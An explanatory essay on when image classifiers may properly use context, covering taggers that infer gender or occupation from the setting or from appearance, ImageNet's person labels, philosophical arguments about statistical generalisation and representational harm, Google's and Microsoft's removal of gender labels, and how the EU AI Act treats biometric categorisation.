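Many researchers accept some uses of context but not others. Neuhaus and colleagues note that people use context to become more confident, and they call an incidental feature harmful when it is enough to produce the label without the object. For example, a classifier labeled an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". Lynch and colleagues use the same test. Neuhaus and colleagues add a second case, in which two categories share a feature. ImageNet has pictures of both fireboats and fountains with jets of water, and a classifier may link the jets to the category that has more of them, then give that label to pictures of the other.

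So a classifier may use context to help identify an object, but not as a substitute for evidence of the object itself. This is a sensible default for labels that name objects, since it would let the classifier use grass as evidence for an uncertain "cow" but not label an empty field "cow". The rule can lower average accuracy, because the best classifier in the original two-cue example always follows the background. It also offers little guidance on labels such as "seashore", which name the setting.

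The distinction between context that sharpens the evidence from an object and context that replaces it is hard to apply when the object is barely visible. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2008), in *From Appearance to Context-Based Recognition*, found that people need context to recognise objects accurately in low-resolution images. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) then found that people given only the context were about as accurate as people given only the object's appearance. If the surroundings are as good a guide as the object, relying on them could be called either sharpening or replacing. Neuhaus and colleagues' test would allow it if the object is really there, but a classifier can't reliably determine that from a blurred image.

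The rule also doesn't settle what should happen when the usual context is missing. If grass makes a classifier more confident that it sees a cow, the absence of grass has to make it less confident, or its probabilities won't be consistent. In the earlier version of the example with a more reliable shape cue, the classifier always followed the shape, but its confidence dropped from 99.9% to 72% when the background didn't match. A tagging service that returns only labels above 90% would tag the cow in the field and omit the cow on the beach, even though the background never replaced the animal as evidence in either picture. Lowering the cut-off would restore the missing label but also add some false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often cows appear on beaches and how much it matters to miss one.

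## When is it wrong to infer something about a person from the setting?

The rule that context may add to the evidence from an object but not replace it works best when the label names something visible, and many labels for people don't. For example, a tagger might label a photograph of a woman in a garage "man" and a photograph of a female doctor in hospital scrubs "nurse".

Mistakes like these can come from three kinds of inference. A tagger may infer an occupation from the setting, for example by tagging anyone in a garage as a mechanic. It may infer gender from the setting, for example by tagging someone in a garage as a man. Or it may infer an occupation or a character trait from someone's appearance. The doctor's case probably combines two of these. Her scrubs are good evidence that she works in health care, but doctors and nurses both wear them. If the tagger applied "nurse" because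 of her face or long hair, it inferred her occupation from her appearance.

### Can a picture show it?

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) examined the 2,832 labels for people in the full version of ImageNet, which has far more categories than the usual 1,000. Twelve graduate students first marked 1,593 labels as unsafe, meaning that they were insulting or could cause offence when misapplied. Their instructions gave "Woman" and "Christian" as examples of the second kind. Crowdworkers then rated how easily they could picture each of the other 1,239, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Only 158 averaged 4 or more, and "vegetarian", "epidemiologist" and "policyholder" were among those that did not.

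ImageNet had pictures even for labels that can't be judged from a picture. Yang and colleagues explain that a search engine still returns the most distinctive pictures for such a word. A search for "Bahamian" finds people in traditional costume, so a classifier trained on the results would probably learn to recognize the costume. Annotators also tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a given thing.

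A classifier can score well on a label that its pictures don't really show. The researchers trained a network on 143 of the labels. It recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, in 89% of the test pictures, apparently because the search had mostly found ancient objects. The crowdworkers had rated "ancient" only 2.5.

The ratings measure how easily a word brings an image to mind, so they aren't a reliable guide to visibility either. "Daughter" scored 5.0, though nothing visible distinguishes daughters from other women and girls. The researchers considered "nurse" so easy to imagine that they used it to check the quality of the crowdworkers' answers. But if the image that comes to mind is a woman in scrubs, she could also be a doctor.

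Yang and colleagues ask whether the label "basketball player" should be replaced with a description of a person interacting with a basketball. A tagger could similarly return "person repairing a car" or "person in scrubs". These tags describe what is visible in the image, so they remain true even if the person repairing the car is an amateur or the person in scrubs is a doctor.

Gender is harder to classify as visible or invisible. Yang and colleagues recorded only perceived gender in their pictures, because a person's gender identity may not be visible. The tag "woman" could mean that someone looks like a woman to most viewers, which a photograph can often show. It could also mean that the person is a woman, and her looks are evidence of that but not proof. A garage in the background is irrelevant to whether she looks like a woman, and it is only weak evidence of whether she is one when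 she is in plain view.

Inferring character traits is the clearest case of a wrong inference. Nothing in a face shows that a person is intelligent or a criminal, so better pictures wouldn't help. A classifier that returns such labels can only reproduce other people's associations, like the tagger that applied "intelligence" almost exclusively to men.

### The case for using statistics

Statistical discrimination means treating someone a certain way because of statistics about a group they belong to, as insurers do when they charge young drivers more. Lever, who discusses its use in police stops, reports that the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sees nothing obviously wrong with the practice in itself. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical.

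One argument for this view is that everyone has to rely on generalisations. Even seemingly direct evidence, such as a badge that reads "Doctor", is informative only because people who wear such badges are usually doctors.

By this standard, a tagger may count the garage as evidence but may not let it outweigh better evidence. When Clarifai tagged clearly visible women in a garage as men, it failed even this permissive standard. The doctor has a weaker complaint, because if her gender is the only clue in the picture to whether she is a nurse or a doctor, the tagger has made the best use of the information it had.

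But that is a strange account of treating her as an individual. It implies that the tagger would treat her more fully as an individual if it also used her race, her age and the neighbourhood in the background, as long as they helped to predict her job. The statistics may also result from unfairness. If few women become mechanics partly because people expect mechanics to be men, a tagger that repeats the expectation may help to keep the number low. Lippert-Rasmussen could reply that such a tagger is wrong because of its effects, not because it uses statistics.

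The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler has argued that in a society where race and gender are linked to many other facts, someone who refuses to use those statistical links will judge some things less accurately. To see how much less, imagine 1,000 photographs of hospital staff in scrubs, showing 640 female nurses, 160 female doctors, 80 male nurses and 120 male doctors, in which only gender helps to tell nurses from doctors.

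| Tagging rule | Correct tags | Female doctors tagged "nurse" | Male doctors tagged "nurse" | Male nurses tagged "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" for everyone | 720 | 160 | 120 | 0 |
| "Nurse" for women, "doctor" for men | 760 | 160 | 0 | 80 |
| "Person in scrubs" for everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using gender raises the tagger's accuracy from 72% to 76%. The tagger mislabels all 160 female doctors either way, but using gender corrects its mistakes about male doctors, so the only doctors it still mislabels are women. Whether the rule is worse for women depends on whether one counts only the mistakes about them or compares those with the mistakes about men.

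Ignoring gender lowers accuracy by four percentage points in this example. A less specific tag, such as "person in scrubs", avoids both kinds of mistake, but it doesn't help someone searching a photo library for nurses.

Statistics about a setting are more useful when the person is hidden, as in the pictures of hairdressers that several small models mostly labelled male. The best case for letting a garage influence the gender tag is a mechanic behind a welding mask, but only if the tagger has to guess.

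### How an accurate generalisation can wrong someone

In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) agrees that the duty to treat people as individuals doesn't rule out generalisations. Eidelson bases this duty on autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. On such a view, judging someone as if their own choices counted for nothing is disrespectful. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson adds that inferences from race need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them. Something similar may be true of gender. A woman who trained as a mechanic when few garages hired women probably needed unusual determination, which someone who ignored her gender would miss.

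This explains the doctor's complaint well. She became a doctor through years of study and many decisions, and the tag "nurse" replaces that history with a guess based on her sex. The explanation works less well for the woman in the garage, whose complaint is about her gender, not anything she chose. The tagger arguably used her choice of workplace as evidence against her being a woman, but the tag would be just as wrong if she had only come to collect her car.

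It is also unclear who has failed to respect her. A tagger can't respect anyone, and its developer doesn't know about her, so the duty would have to apply to the developer's decision to offer the tag. But a photograph reveals so few of a person's choices that giving those choices proper weight might mean not guessing.

The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong the person it is about even if the evidence supports it. Philosophers often discuss an incident from 1995 in which a white woman at a Washington club mistook the Black historian John Hope Franklin for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Even if most of the Black men in the building were attendants, Franklin had good reason to object. She had inferred his occupation from his appearance and the setting, much as the tagger did with the doctor.

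Basu's view seems to require people to disbelieve what their evidence supports, which many philosophers find hard to accept. It is also hard to apply to a tagger, which presumably has no beliefs. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's version avoids much of this difficulty by distinguishing between thinking something is probable and treating it as settled. The woman at the club could have thought Franklin was probably an attendant and still asked before handing over her ticket.

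A tagger can make the same distinction. In the example above, it could record an 80% chance that a woman in scrubs is a nurse and still return only "person in scrubs". In the garage example, it could use the setting to adjust the probability that the person is a man without returning the label "man".

Bolinger has to explain why an 80% chance isn't enough here if it would be enough elsewhere. Suppose a blurred badge also makes it 80% likely that someone is a nurse. The risk of a mistake in that one picture is the same, but blurred badges affect people more or less at random, while a rule based on gender mislabels every female doctor. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it is about the pattern of mistakes across many pictures and doesn't show that the evidence in any single picture was weaker.

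### Harm to a group

The harmfulness standard can also count the effects on people who aren't in the picture. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, describe four ways in which taggers can lower the standing of a whole social group:

- Reifying a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. A tagger does this if it sorts everyone into "man" or "woman" by appearance.
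- Stereotyping means applying an overgeneralised belief about a group, as when taggers return "nurse" for female doctors.
- Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect. An example is the tag "costume" for a religious group's wedding clothes.
- Erasing a group means failing to recognise its members or things that matter to them. A tagger would do this if it didn't return "person" for people wearing hijabs.

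They add that a tagger can harm individuals by denying them the chance to say for themselves which groups they belong to. The woman in the garage suffers this harm when the tagger labels her a man. If the tagger does this to many women in garages, it also reinforces the stereotype that mechanics are men.

A correct tag can also stereotype people. Google's labels for members of Congress were mostly accurate, but they mentioned jobs more often for men and looks more often for women. This suggested that work matters more for men and looks matter more for women. Katzman and colleagues give reasons to expect such harms but don't measure how much tags change what people believe, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

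### Why the remedies conflict

Removing the tags "man" and "woman" to stop a tagger from reifying gender can erase the people the change was meant to protect. Katzman and colleagues imagine a photograph of suffragists marching, tagged only "people", "walking" and "street". All three tags are accurate, but they omit that the marchers are women, which is the reason for the march.

Other remedies have the same problem. A developer could make a tagger return similar tags for different groups, but that might hide real differences in how those groups live. Removing the tag "menorah" would prevent a tagger from misapplying it, but the tagger would then name Christian objects and not Jewish ones.

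The case for keeping descriptions is strongest for blind people, who often depend on automatic tags to know what a picture shows. A sighted person looking at a friend's holiday photograph usually forms an impression of each person's gender and approximate age. A blind person given only the description "three people on a beach" learns much less. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the developers of a tagger for blind users might reasonably decide that omitting social groups is worse than sometimes getting them wrong, while a social media company might remove the same tags.

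A possible compromise is to describe visible details, such as "a person with long hair and blue overalls beside a car". That would avoid stating the woman's gender, but many listeners would infer it from the hair. The stereotype would then come from the listener instead of the tagger, which is an improvement in one respect, because the listener knows what the guess is based on and can doubt it.

This argument supports describing the person, but not using the garage to do it. A blind user who asks who is in the picture wants to know what a sighted person would see. If the tagger labels the person "man" because of the tools on the wall, the user gets a false description and can't check it.

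### What companies have removed

In February 2020, Google decided that its Cloud Vision service would return "person" instead of "man" or "woman", according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). In VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, a spokesperson says that gender "cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the company wanted to avoid unfair bias.

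Appearance is a good guide to gender for most people, so the explanation is too strong if it denies this. VentureBeat cites a study in which taggers from several other companies were more than 95% accurate for men and women who weren't transgender. But they misidentified 38% of trans men as women. They also misidentified everyone who had no gender identity, which was unavoidable because they had no correct label to return.

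In 2022, Microsoft announced a similar change to a different kind of service in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The company withdrew features of its Face service intended to infer gender, age and emotional state, and others that detected smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up. New customers lost access on June 21, 2022, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft said such features could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services.

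But Microsoft kept them for what it called controlled accessibility scenarios, including Seeing AI, its app for blind people. This is close to the solution Katzman and colleagues describe, in which the acceptable labels depend on who will use them. So Microsoft didn't consider the inference wrong in every case.

Both companies removed labels, but removing a label doesn't stop a classifier from using a feature. A tagger that no longer returns "man" can't apply that label to the woman in the garage, but it can still return "nurse" for the doctor because of her face, or "hairstyle" for women more often than for men. Removing the label can also make the remaining bias harder to detect, since outsiders can no longer use the service's gender tags to test whether the setting affects how it classifies people.

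### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some inferences about people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that one of its bans covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by their race, their religion or philosophical beliefs, their politics, their sexual orientation or sex life, or whether they belong to a trade union. Gender and occupation aren't on the list.

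Biometric data concerns a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or the way they walk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, sorting people by clothing or accessories doesn't count as biometric categorisation under the Act, so the scrubs fall outside the ban, and presumably the garage does too. The Commission's guidance treats inferring someone's religion from a tattoo as a banned practice, but, oddly, inferring it from a headscarf would apparently fall outside this ban. Data protection law might still restrict it.

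The Act also bans most systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* distinguish what a camera can see from what someone concludes from it. They count concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that the person is smiling. The same reasoning would allow the label "person in scrubs" and raise doubts about "nurse", but the guidelines don't extend it to occupations. They are also non-binding, as Freshfields (2025) notes, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

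Inferring gender from a face counts as biometric categorisation, though it isn't banned. *Recital 16*, on the European Commission's website, lists sex among the categories. It excludes from biometric categorisation features that are purely ancillary to another service, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own face.

Some permitted uses still count as high-risk and carry extra duties. SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" as high-risk. Sex is a protected characteristic in EU discrimination law, but the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the guidelines refers to attributes with special protection under data protection law, which don't include gender. It is therefore uncertain whether a system that only infers gender from faces is high-risk.

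A system can also be high-risk because of its purpose, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. A program that assesses job applicants from their photographs would have such a purpose, but an ordinary photo tagger does not.

*Article 10 Data and Data Governance* summarizes the standards that providers of high-risk systems must meet for their training and test data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Providers must also look for biases that could endanger health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them.

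These duties haven't started yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, FEDIL gives a new date of August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The later date would presumably apply to many of the medical classifiers that can mistake a hospital's marks for disease.

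The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes it easier to look for biases. Such checks need records of people's race, which data protection law normally restricts. The amendment allows providers and users of any AI system to process this data if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious biases. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment states that it creates no duty to look for biases in systems that aren't high-risk.

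The ban on biometric categorisation exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The Act's text, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 30* (2024), gives the example of sorting images by hair colour. Developers need such labels to calculate worst-group accuracy, so without the exemption, the ban could have made some shortcuts harder to find.

None of these EU rules forbids a classifier from relying on an incidental feature as such. The bans on biometric categorisation and emotion recognition come closest, because they prohibit drawing certain conclusions from a person's body, but a garage is part of the background. The data rules apply to the contents of a collection and the biases that result from it.

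The duties could still indirectly affect whether a program relies on the setting. Suppose a hiring program gives women lower scores because it associates workshops with men, and this leads to illegal discrimination. Once the duties apply, the provider will have to correct the bias, and could do so by training the program to ignore the workshop. Adding more pictures of women in workshops might also be enough, even if the program still used the workshop to judge who looked like a mechanic.
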